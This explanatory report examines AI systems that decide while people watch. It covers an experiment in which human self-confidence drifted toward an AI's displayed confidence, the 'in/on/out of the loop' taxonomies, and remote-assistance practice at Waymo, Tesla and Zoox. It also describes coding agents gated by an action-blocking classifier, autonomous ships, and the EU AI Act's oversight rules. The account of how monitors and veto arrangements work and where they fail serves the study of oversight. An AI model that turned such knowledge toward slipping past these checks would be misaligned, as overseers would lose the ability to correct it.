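# AI as decision maker under human supervision: what watching does to trust, self-confidence and error detection

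## What does it mean for an AI to decide while a person supervises?

An AI system decides under human supervision when its decision takes effect without anyone's approval while a person watches it work. The person may be able to stop or change the decision, or may only be able to watch. This arrangement existed long before machine learning, in autopilots, industrial plants and remotely operated vehicles, and much of the vocabulary comes from those systems. Someone who used to make the decision now has to judge the machine's, and how readily she objects depends partly on how much she trusts the machine and how sure she is of her own view.

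A supervisor's own view may not stay independent of the AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, ran an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed. They found no detectable difference between people who worked with the AI and people who only watched it. This result needs careful interpretation because researchers use "supervision", "trust" and "confidence" to mean several different things.

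### Three ways of sharing a decision

Li and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the advisor paradigm, the AI gives its prediction and the person makes the final decision. In the peer paradigm, the person and the AI each give an answer, and a fixed rule combines the two. In the supervisor paradigm, the AI's decision takes effect automatically while a person watches.

In an invented case modelled on the task in their experiment, Ana reads a short profile of a worker (his age, occupation, education and weekly hours) and has to say whether he earns more than $50,000 a year. She is 70% sure that he does. The AI predicts that he does not, with a stated confidence of 85%.

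If the AI is her advisor, Ana sees its answer and then gives the final one. She can keep her answer of "over $50,000", perhaps with less confidence than before, or switch to the AI's. The AI's 85% affects the final answer only through its influence on her.

Under the peer paradigm, a rule determines the final answer. Li and colleagues used the simplest rule, which takes the more confident answer and picks at random in a tie. The AI is 85% confident and Ana is 70% confident, so the outcome is "not over $50,000", and Ana cannot change it once she has seen the AI's answer. If she had said 90%, the rule would have chosen her answer.

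The outcome is the same under the supervisor paradigm, but this time because the AI makes the decision. Even if Ana were 90% or 99% sure of her own answer, the worker would still be recorded as earning $50,000 or less, unless she had some power to intervene.

According to Li and colleagues, the advisor paradigm is the most common of the three in research and in practice. Its appeal is that a person is responsible for the decision in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where no AI can guarantee that a particular prediction is right. The argument for the supervisor paradigm assumes that the AI decides at least as well as people do and that someone is available to handle the occasional case it cannot.

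### Watching with a veto and without one

"Supervision" covers two positions. An observer sees the AI's decisions but cannot change them, while a supervisor can also intervene, for instance with a veto. If Ana holds a veto, the AI's answer stands unless she acts in time. As an observer, she can only revise her opinion of the worker, the AI and her own judgement.

Li and colleagues put their participants in the observer's position. They reasoned that people rarely intervene in this paradigm, and that those who do go through essentially the same process as someone with an AI advisor. This is a fair way to isolate the common case, but a person with a veto has to decide every time whether to use it, even when she lets the decision pass. Her silence also lets the AI's decision take effect, whereas silence from a person with an AI advisor produces no decision. These differences might change how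 closely people look or how sure they feel, but we cannot learn from a study of observers whether they do.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), an analysis of the causal roles that people play in AI systems, discusses the person who could intervene but deliberately does not. Her choice makes no causal difference to that particular output, but she would have stopped a defective one. Baum and Laux hold that much of effective oversight consists of watching in this way without intervening. A log of decisions can therefore look the same whether the person watching was careful and found nothing wrong, was careless, or had no power to intervene.

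*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring together with intervening, so someone who only observes does not exercise oversight, whatever her job title. Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has the control to carry it out. The relevant information has to reach her, and she has to notice it and read it correctly. She also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act while an intervention is still feasible. A veto that exists only on paper therefore does not make someone a supervisor in any useful sense. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

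### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on weapons, software and regulation usually describe these positions by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American military usage:

- **In the loop:** the weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected.
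- **On the loop:** operators can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement.
- **Out of the loop:** once someone has activated it, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention.

Software developers have adopted the same phrases for coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on their own. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines "in the loop" as a person approving every consequential action before it runs. A person "on the loop" follows alerts or a dashboard and steps in on exceptions. When the person is "out of the loop", the agent acts alone except for occasional guidance, which is a looser standard than the military one.

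Baum and Laux think the spatial picture obscures more than it reveals, and they replace it with a test of what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be issued unless she acts, she is in the loop, and they compare her to a gate. If the decision is issued anyway but she could have prevented or changed it, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. A compulsory sign-off therefore puts a person in the loop, even if she signs routinely.

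The test classifies Ana's positions fairly cleanly. She is a gate when the AI advises her, and arguably also under the peer paradigm, because the rule needs her answer and her confidence even in the cases she loses. With a veto, she is a switch. As an observer she is neither, so she is out of the loop even though she sees every decision.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. She is in the loop for the lane changes and on the loop for the route. During emergency braking she can only observe, although she may have been able to adjust the braking settings beforehand.

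### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had already proposed a finer division, a ten-step scale of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that they proposed the scale because people at the time tended to think a system was either automated or not. The table below paraphrases the scale as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000. Its last column applies later terms that are not part of the scale.

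| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop: advisor paradigm |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop: compulsory approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop: supervisor with a veto |
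| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Observer, if she can change nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if she asks | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The peer paradigm has no row of its own because each level fixes in advance who makes the final decision, whereas the highest-confidence rule gives it to the person or the AI, whichever is more confident in that case.

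Baum and Laux object that the scale treats every step as a difference of degree. Between levels 5 and 6 the person's role changes in kind, because the computer no longer needs her approval and only has to give her time to veto. By the same reasoning there is another break between levels 6 and 7, where the veto disappears, which separates a supervisor from an observer. This line blurs a little in practice, because a person at level 7 may review the logs every week and have the system adjusted. Baum and Laux still count her as on the loop, "asynchronously", because she can correct future decisions, although she cannot change the current one. The observers in Li and colleagues' experiment could change neither current nor future decisions.

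Critics have complained that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan responds in his book that the scale in the 1978 report was never meant to provide that guidance.

### Confidence and calibration

AI confidence is the probability an AI assigns to its own prediction being correct. Many classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, produce this number for each case, such as the 85% for Ana's worker. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions over a whole set of cases. Self-confidence, as Li and colleagues use the term, is the human counterpart of AI confidence, such as Ana's 70%.

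Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the AI is right in about 85 of every 100 cases where it states 85% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level. If Ana is right in 55 of every 100 cases where she says 70%, she is overconfident. A single case can't show whether a judge is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated judge who says 85% is wrong in about 15 of every 100 cases.

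The peer paradigm shows why calibration matters. Suppose that Ana and the AI are both well calibrated, that they draw on independent evidence, and that half of all workers earn more than $50,000. The probability that this worker earns $50,000 or less is then

(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) ≈ 0.71.

The AI's answer is more likely to be correct than Ana's, although its chance of being correct is below 85%. Suppose instead that Ana reports 90% confidence in cases where she is right only 55% of the time. Under the rule, she decides, but repeating the calculation with 0.45 and 0.55 in place of 0.30 and 0.70 shows that the AI's answer has an 82% chance of being correct. The rule also depends on the two confidences carrying separate information. Li and colleagues point out that if a person's confidence comes to follow the AI's, it no longer helps show which of them should handle which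 case.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applies research on trust between people to machines, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Ana trusts the AI if she expects it to classify tomorrow's workers well, cannot be certain that it will, and stands to lose if it does not. Lee and See hold that trust arises only when a person depends on the agent for something related to her goals, so someone who watches an AI with nothing at stake may have an opinion of its accuracy without trusting it in their sense.

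Reliance is the behaviour of following the system or leaving the task to it. Ana relies on the AI when she passes on its answers without checking them. Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Ana has seen the AI get most of her cases right (belief), she comes to expect good work from it (trust), she plans to leave the routine files to it (intention), and then she does so (reliance).

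Trust does not always determine whether a person uses automation. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on, or find that the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. A person with too much to do may leave a task to a system she half distrusts because otherwise it would not get done. Someone may also trust the automation but trust herself more, and so carry on by hand. For this reason, Lee and See refuse to define trust as a behaviour. A researcher who did so would attribute to trust the effects of time pressure, effort and self-confidence.

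Calibration can also describe trust. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Poor calibration contributes to two kinds of failure, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. For example, after a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. A crew's failure to intervene is not enough to show that they trusted the system too much. They may have been busy, or they may have been complacent, checking the system less than its real error rate warranted.

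An observer does not choose whether to rely on the AI, so she cannot misuse or disuse it. Researchers can ask her how much she trusts the AI and how confident she is in herself, but they cannot measure her reliance, because she never chooses whether to follow or override the AI's decisions.

Lee and See list self-confidence among the influences on reliance. In studies of operators, this means a person's belief that she can do the task by hand, such as running a plant without the automatic controller. That belief is about a skill she uses on many occasions, whereas Ana's 70% is about one worker and can be checked against a right answer. An experienced loan officer may be certain that she can do her job without a computer and still be only 55% sure about the application on her desk. Because the two kinds of confidence can easily differ, evidence that an AI changes one does not establish that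 it changes the other.

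## Where do AI systems already decide while people watch?

Li and colleagues expect people in the supervisor paradigm to spend most of their time observing and to intervene only after a report of an anomaly. Their example is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars make all the normal driving decisions while remote staff help in exceptional or complex situations. According to Waymo's own documents, its remote staff do step in only when a problem comes up, but they do not watch the cars in between.

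### What Waymo's remote staff do

According to Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor vehicles. They answer requests from a car's automated driving system, which can use or reject their advice. Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked seven self-driving companies about their remote staff. His office published the letter with replies from other companies, including Tesla, Zoox and the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026).

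When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its path, its software sends a question to a pool of agents. A free agent with the right certification reviews the scene and answers, and her next request may come from a different car. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the car's software controls the driving throughout. Waymo says in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

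This is close to the advisor paradigm with the roles swapped, because the person makes a recommendation and the AI makes the final decision. The agent also has no veto. Waymo describes no way for her to stop a moving car on her own initiative, and she would have to be watching to know when to stop it. The company has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but it says nobody has used the tool outside training.

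Waymo sells rides in cars that drive themselves, so it has a commercial reason to play down its staff's role, but an outside account of one incident shows the same pattern. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes an incident involving an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

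The car started the intervention, as Waymo says its cars do. It was right to stop, and it moved off only after a person gave it the wrong answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, cites the incident as a reason to doubt their assurances that the cars will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is fair, because Waymo designed its software to refuse a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions, but the agent in Austin supplied a fact instead of a path. A car that relies on a person to tell it whether a bus's signals are active probably has little basis for rejecting the answer.

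### How many vehicles each person covers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles for each agent. This is only a rough guide to workload, because some cars are always off the road and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing. Waymo treats its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential.

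The number of trips gives a better idea of how much attention a ride can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. The staff time available for each trip is therefore at most

(11,760 × 60) / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes,

and this includes the time agents spend waiting for a request. One person could still keep an eye on many cars at once on a map, but there are far too few agents for anyone to follow each ride from start to finish. The arithmetic supports Waymo's description without depending on its account of what the agents do.

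The February figures are already out of date. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October and attributed the plan to a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources. At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile.

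Nobody outside the companies knows how often remote staff change what a car does. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would be uninformative because the cars resolve most of them alone, but it could fix that by also publishing the number that agents resolve.

According to a commentary on the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. An operator with only three cars could plausibly watch them all.

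### Other vehicle companies

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the industry's remote workers as a "small army of human overseers". In their replies to the senator, the companies describe several different jobs.

Aurora's specialists, like Waymo's, can only give information or advice. If nobody responds to a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, assistants can also approve choices the vehicle proposes that fall outside its normal driving behaviour. The vehicle's software then checks the choice again and can still reject or delay it.

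Tesla gives its operators the most power. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. But they too wait for a request from the car or a rider. They monitor a queue of these requests, and Tesla does not let them connect to a car at will.

Zoox comes closest to the situation that Li and colleagues describe. Zoox says that its remote team monitors its robotaxis, but that team members are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request for help. Between requests, a team member with a car on her screen is in much the same position as an observer.

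### Coding agents

People who use coding agents often watch them work and can stop them at any time. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action before running it. Users could turn this off and let the agent act without approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used the company's AI agent between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

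Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who quit after ten, so the figures do not show that anyone's habits changed with experience.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. They interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Claude, the model behind the product, classified the interruptions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations.

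On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Waymo's cars also ask people questions, but a Claude Code user can step in without waiting for one.

By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that approving every action was a poor form of supervision. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, the messages that ask them to allow an action. This high rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most of the actions are safe and routine. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they looked harder when judging the direction of the work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

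The new default, auto mode, passes each action through a classifier that blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user has changed from a gate to a switch, and the classifier, another AI, is now the gate.

A supervisor can stop an AI system while it acts only if she is present. Anthropic gives the example of Nuro, a self-driving company, which runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. Nobody supervises each action as it happens, but the engineers are still in the loop for the result if the code cannot be used without their approval.

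OpenAI's agents supply a counterexample to the idea that people mostly observe. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that over half of the company's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This sounds far higher than Anthropic's 9%, but one figure counts tasks and the other counts turns. If a person had an independent 9% chance of interrupting each turn, then over a task of ten turns the chance of at least one interruption would be

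1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61.

A person can therefore leave the great majority of an agent's turns alone and still intervene in most of its long tasks.

### Remotely supervised ships

Shipping distinguishes remote control of a vessel from remote supervision. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and their operators on shore. In remote control mode, the operator steers the vessel in real time, so the AI is not the decision maker. In remote supervision mode, the vessel navigates itself and the operator intervenes only when needed.

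Remote supervision has two roles. A backup operator evaluates the incoming navigational information and decides for herself whether to take over, so she has to keep watching because nothing else will tell her to act. A passive-control operator stays on standby until the system explicitly requests her. Her job is much closer to a Waymo agent's, except that she can take control of the vessel.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, sorts autonomous ships into four degrees that do not distinguish between backup and standby operators. The first covers ships with automated processes and decision support, the second and third cover remotely controlled ships with and without seafarers on board, and the fourth covers fully autonomous ships. Zhang and colleagues note that even at the fourth degree, people on shore still support control and monitoring, so a "fully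 autonomous" ship could have either kind of operator or both. Several of the vessels they describe are demonstrators or prototypes, so these roles are better established in design documents than in everyday practice.

### Why organisations choose this arrangement

One reason AI systems decide while people watch is that there are often too many decisions for a person to approve each one. Anthropic says that with permission prompts, developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. If a person had to approve each driving decision, a robotaxi company would need at least one attentive person per car and would save little by removing the driver.

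Response time matters most when the AI controls something that moves. Waymo's median one-way delay between a car and its remote staff is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad, not counting the time a person takes to react. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. For this reason, Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car and consults people only on questions that can wait a few seconds.

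Organisations also expect to save money or get more done. Zhang and colleagues list lower operating and crew costs among the advantages of autonomous ships. Anthropic found that auto mode users among its business customers submitted about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose the mode may already have been more productive.

The case for the arrangement also depends on the AI deciding at least as well as people do, and Li and colleagues mention freedom from human cognitive biases as a further advantage. The evidence that deployed systems decide that well is encouraging but comes largely from the companies themselves:

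- **Cars:** Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million autonomous miles. This is a result for the whole service, including its remote staff, so it does not show how well the cars would do without them.
- **Coding agents:** Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers, of whom 13.6% refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and because every test command was dangerous, the comparison could not reveal how often the classifier blocks safe ones.
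- **Ships:** estimates that Zhang and colleagues cite attribute 89% to 96% of collisions to human error. But a collision caused by a person is not necessarily one that a machine would have avoided, and the operators on shore can make errors too.

The coding result is evidence against one form of human review, in which people approve a long series of mostly harmless actions. It doesn't show how well people do when they watch a system run and can stop it.

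### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a decision, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. All of these measures must suit the system's risk, its autonomy and the context of use.

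The AI's decision may therefore take effect without approval, as long as someone can intervene. A person who could only observe would not satisfy the article. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate, and someone who cannot change anything cannot reduce those risks. A stricter rule applies to identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In most of these cases, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

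These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing creditworthiness, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 27 moved the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

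Even then, Article 14 will apply to few of the systems described here. A bank that automates its loan decisions will have to comply. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and marine equipment, which have their own European safety laws. The Act does not list software development as a high-risk use.

### Observers and supervisors with a veto

The deployments differ mainly in who starts an intervention and in what the person can then do.

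| Deployment | Who starts an intervention | What the person can do | Her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote assistance | The car | Give advice that the car may reject | Adviser on call, not watching |
| Tesla's remote assistance | The car or a rider | Change the car's path or, rarely, drive it slowly | On call, with control once connected |
| Zoox's remote team | The car | Monitor the fleet and give guidance on request | Close to an observer between requests |
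| Coding agent that asks permission | The agent | Approve or refuse each action | In the loop |
| Coding agent in auto mode, user present | The user, the agent or the classifier | Interrupt at any time | Supervisor with a veto |
| Coding agent running overnight | Nobody until morning | Accept or reject the finished work | Out of the loop during the run |
| Ship with a backup operator | The operator | Take control | Supervisor with a veto |
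| Ship with a standby operator | The ship | Take control on request | On call |

The clearest examples of supervisors with a veto are the coding agent's user who stays at her desk and the ship's backup operator. Li and colleagues chose Waymo as their example, but its remote assistance agents are neither supervisors nor observers. Zoox's team comes closest to observing, but its members gain some influence once a car sends a request.

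These organisations can unintentionally leave people watching decisions they have no chance to affect, because the system acts faster than they can respond. A developer may have the right to interrupt her coding agent at any moment, but if it deletes a file before she has read the command, she can't prevent the deletion.

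## What did the experiment on merely watching an AI do and find?

Robotaxi staff, ship operators and developers differ in what they see, what they can change and the consequences they face from a mistake, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of watching itself. An experiment can keep the task and the AI the same and vary only the person's role. Li and colleagues did this with 270 people in the United States, who worked with the AI as an advisor, a peer or a decision maker they could only watch. They tested whether people's average self-confidence would move towards the AI's average confidence, which they call confidence alignment, and whether the person's role affected this.

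### The task and the AI

Like Ana, participants predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles came from a public dataset of 48,842 people. Each one listed the person's age, years of education, type of employer, occupation, marital status, gender, race and weekly working hours. A tutorial explained how income varied with each of these details, and participants had to answer a check question correctly before they could start.

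The AI was a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many simple decision trees. Li and colleagues trained it on two-thirds of the dataset and took the experiment's questions from the remaining third.

For the part of the experiment that involved the AI, the researchers hand-picked 40 questions so that the AI would be right on 32 of them (80%). Its average confidence on these questions was 80.40%, so it was close to well calibrated overall. Its confidence varied across questions with a standard deviation of 9.64 percentage points. The participants' own predictions were right only 63.85% of the time.

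### Three stages of 40 questions

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Connect, an online platform for paid research. The participants were 37 years old on average, and 62% had at least a bachelor's degree. They received $6 for about half an hour's work, plus $2 for each stage in which their accuracy exceeded 90%.

Everyone answered 40 questions alone (the baseline stage), 40 with the AI (the AI stage) and 40 more alone (the follow-up stage). They answered each question by moving a slider left for "under $50,000" or right for "over $50,000". They moved it farther from the middle to show more confidence, from 51% to 100%.

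Participants in the AI stage gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The three paradigms differed only in what happened after the AI's prediction and confidence appeared on the screen.

| | AI as advisor | AI as peer | AI as decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer appears | Participant gives a prediction and self-confidence | The same | The same |
| After it appears | Participant makes the final decision and rates her confidence in it | The more confident answer wins | The AI's prediction takes effect |
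| What the stage's bonus depends on | Accuracy of the final decision | Accuracy of the final decision | Accuracy of the participant's own prediction |

Half of the people in each paradigm also received real-time feedback. After every question, they learned whether their own answer was correct and, in the AI stage, whether the AI's answer and any joint decision were correct. The three paradigms, each with and without feedback, made six conditions of 45 people each, so 90 people were observers.

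In the AI stage, participants had not yet seen the AI's confidence on a question when they rated their own, so they could only be influenced by what it had displayed on earlier questions. A summary by the researchers' university, NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), instead describes participants as already knowing the AI's estimate when they made their predictions. If that were right, a participant who became more confident might simply have been taking good advice about the worker in question. The order that Li and colleagues describe in their paper isolates a broader change in how sure people are before they see any advice on the question.

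### How the experiment measured alignment

For each stage, Li and colleagues averaged a participant's 40 self-confidence ratings and calculated how far this average was from the AI's:

gap = |average self-confidence − 80.40%|.

The vertical bars mean the gap is never negative. If Ana averages 70% in the baseline stage and 75% in the AI stage, her gap falls from 10.4 points to 5.4. If a more confident participant goes from 90% to 85%, his gap falls from 9.6 points to 4.6. Both count as alignment, even though their confidence moved in opposite directions.

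This is a sensible way to test whether people move towards the AI's level from either side, but the average gap doesn't show how many moved in each direction. It can also misclassify someone who overshoots the AI's level. If a participant goes from 78% to 84%, her gap grows from 2.4 points to 3.6, even though she moved in the AI's direction.

The measure also does not compare confidence question by question. Someone who set the slider to 80% on every question, hard or easy, would have a gap of only 0.4 points, even if she disagreed with the AI on half of them. A smaller gap therefore shows that a person's overall confidence came closer to the AI's, but not that she was confident about the same cases.

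### What happened to people's self-confidence

The average gap shrank when the AI was present and was still smaller than at baseline after the AI had gone. Li and colleagues report these changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. The change from baseline was d = −0.421 in the AI stage and d = −0.297 in the follow-up stage, where negative values mean the gap was smaller than at baseline. Changes this large would be very unlikely if the true average gap had stayed the same (p < 0.001 for both).

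The shift partly reversed once people worked alone again. The gap was larger in the follow-up stage than in the AI stage, a small but statistically significant difference (d = 0.124, p = 0.002).

The results for people with an AI advisor give a rough idea of what these numbers mean in percentage points. Their average gap in the AI stage was 7.9 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the gaps of all participants varied about this much, the gap shrank by

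0.421 × 5.2 ≈ 2.2 points

in the AI stage, and was about 1.5 points below its baseline level in the follow-up stage. The exact figures depend on how much the gaps varied in each stage, but people clearly did not adopt the AI's level of confidence wholesale. Among those with an AI advisor, most of the distance remained.

People with an AI advisor also rated their confidence in the final decision they made after seeing the AI's answer. This rating was much closer to the AI's confidence, with an average gap of 3.0 points compared with 7.9 for their initial answers. By then they had new information about the question. In 69% of cases, their initial and final answers both agreed with the AI, and in another 19% they switched to its answer. Li and colleagues suggest that people who accept the AI's advice also partly adopt its confidence in that advice.

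As evidence for this explanation, they report that the gap for final decisions was 3.3 points when people ended up agreeing with the AI and 6.8 points when they did not. Some of this difference could be noise, because people ended up disagreeing in only 12% of cases, about five of each person's 40 questions, and an average of five ratings fluctuates more than an average of 35. The measure counts fluctuations in either direction as distance from the AI, so larger fluctuations make the gap larger.

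Observers rated their confidence only in their own answers, so the experiment did not measure how confident they were in the AI's decisions.

### How feedback changed the result

Real-time feedback weakened the alignment. The table gives Cohen's d for each change in the gap, where negative numbers mean a move towards the AI's confidence and positive numbers mean a move away from it.

| Change in the gap | All participants | Without feedback | With feedback |
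|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline stage to AI stage | −0.421 | −0.527 | −0.315 |
| Baseline stage to follow-up stage | −0.297 | −0.410 | −0.184 (not significant) |
| AI stage to follow-up stage | +0.124 | +0.117 (not significant) | +0.131 (not significant) |

Li and colleagues found that the pattern of change over the three stages differed between people with and without feedback (p = 0.024). They used a test of interaction, which checks whether the effect of one variable (the stage) depends on another (feedback).

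The best estimate from these data is that feedback cut the lasting shift by a little more than half. The table is only weak evidence that feedback eliminated it. Among people with feedback, the change from the baseline stage to the follow-up stage had a p-value of 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Without the correction for making many comparisons at once, the p-value would have been about 0.01. The correction is good practice, but a result that narrowly fails a strict test is poor evidence that nothing happened.

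Li and colleagues attribute the weaker alignment to the difference between the participants' accuracy and the AI's confidence. Participants who got feedback after each question learned that they were right less than two-thirds of the time, which gave them a reason to lower their self-confidence, while the AI's displayed confidence of around 80% drew it upwards. This explanation implies that feedback would not always reduce alignment, because if the participants had also been right 80% of the time, feedback would have drawn their self-confidence towards the same level as the AI did.

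Feedback also began in the baseline stage, so these participants had learned the results of 40 of their own predictions before they started working with the AI. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people know how accurate they are beforehand. Giving feedback only after they have started working with an AI might work less well.

### What the comparison between paradigms supports

Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the three paradigms. They conclude that even merely observing the AI affected people's self-confidence. NUS Computing makes the stronger claim that the effect "wasn't about control—it was about exposure". Whether the data support either claim depends on which difference the researchers tested and how small a difference they could have detected.

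The statistic they report in full is for the main effect of paradigm, F(2,264) = 0.514, p = 0.599. F compares the variation between groups with that among people in the same group, and it tends to be around 1 when the groups do not really differ. A value of 0.514 is therefore no evidence of a difference. But the main effect compares each group's gap averaged over all three stages, including the baseline stage, when nobody had seen the AI and everyone was doing the same thing.

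Suppose all three groups started with a gap of 10 points, which stayed at 10 for the observers but fell to 7 in the other two groups for both later stages. The gap would have fallen by 3 points in those two groups and not at all for the observers, but the averages over all three stages would be 8 and 10, a difference of only 2. A chance difference between the groups at baseline could shrink that difference further or hide it.

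Feedback also had no significant main effect (p = 0.561), but it significantly changed how far people moved. If the researchers had looked only at the main effect, they would have wrongly concluded that feedback made no difference.

The right test for comparing the paradigms is therefore also the interaction, meaning whether the gap changed differently over the three stages depending on the person's role. Li and colleagues report that it was not significant, but give no F or p-value for it. Their preprint also contains no separate alignment result for observers and no equivalence test. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. A non-significant result from an ordinary test doesn't rule out a larger difference, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

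With 90 people per paradigm, a simple comparison of three groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about f = 0.19, where f is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of individuals within each group. By convention, 0.10 is a small effect and 0.25 a medium one. If only the observers differed from the other two groups, f = 0.19 would correspond to a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations, almost as large as the entire shift of 0.421 that the experiment found in the AI stage.

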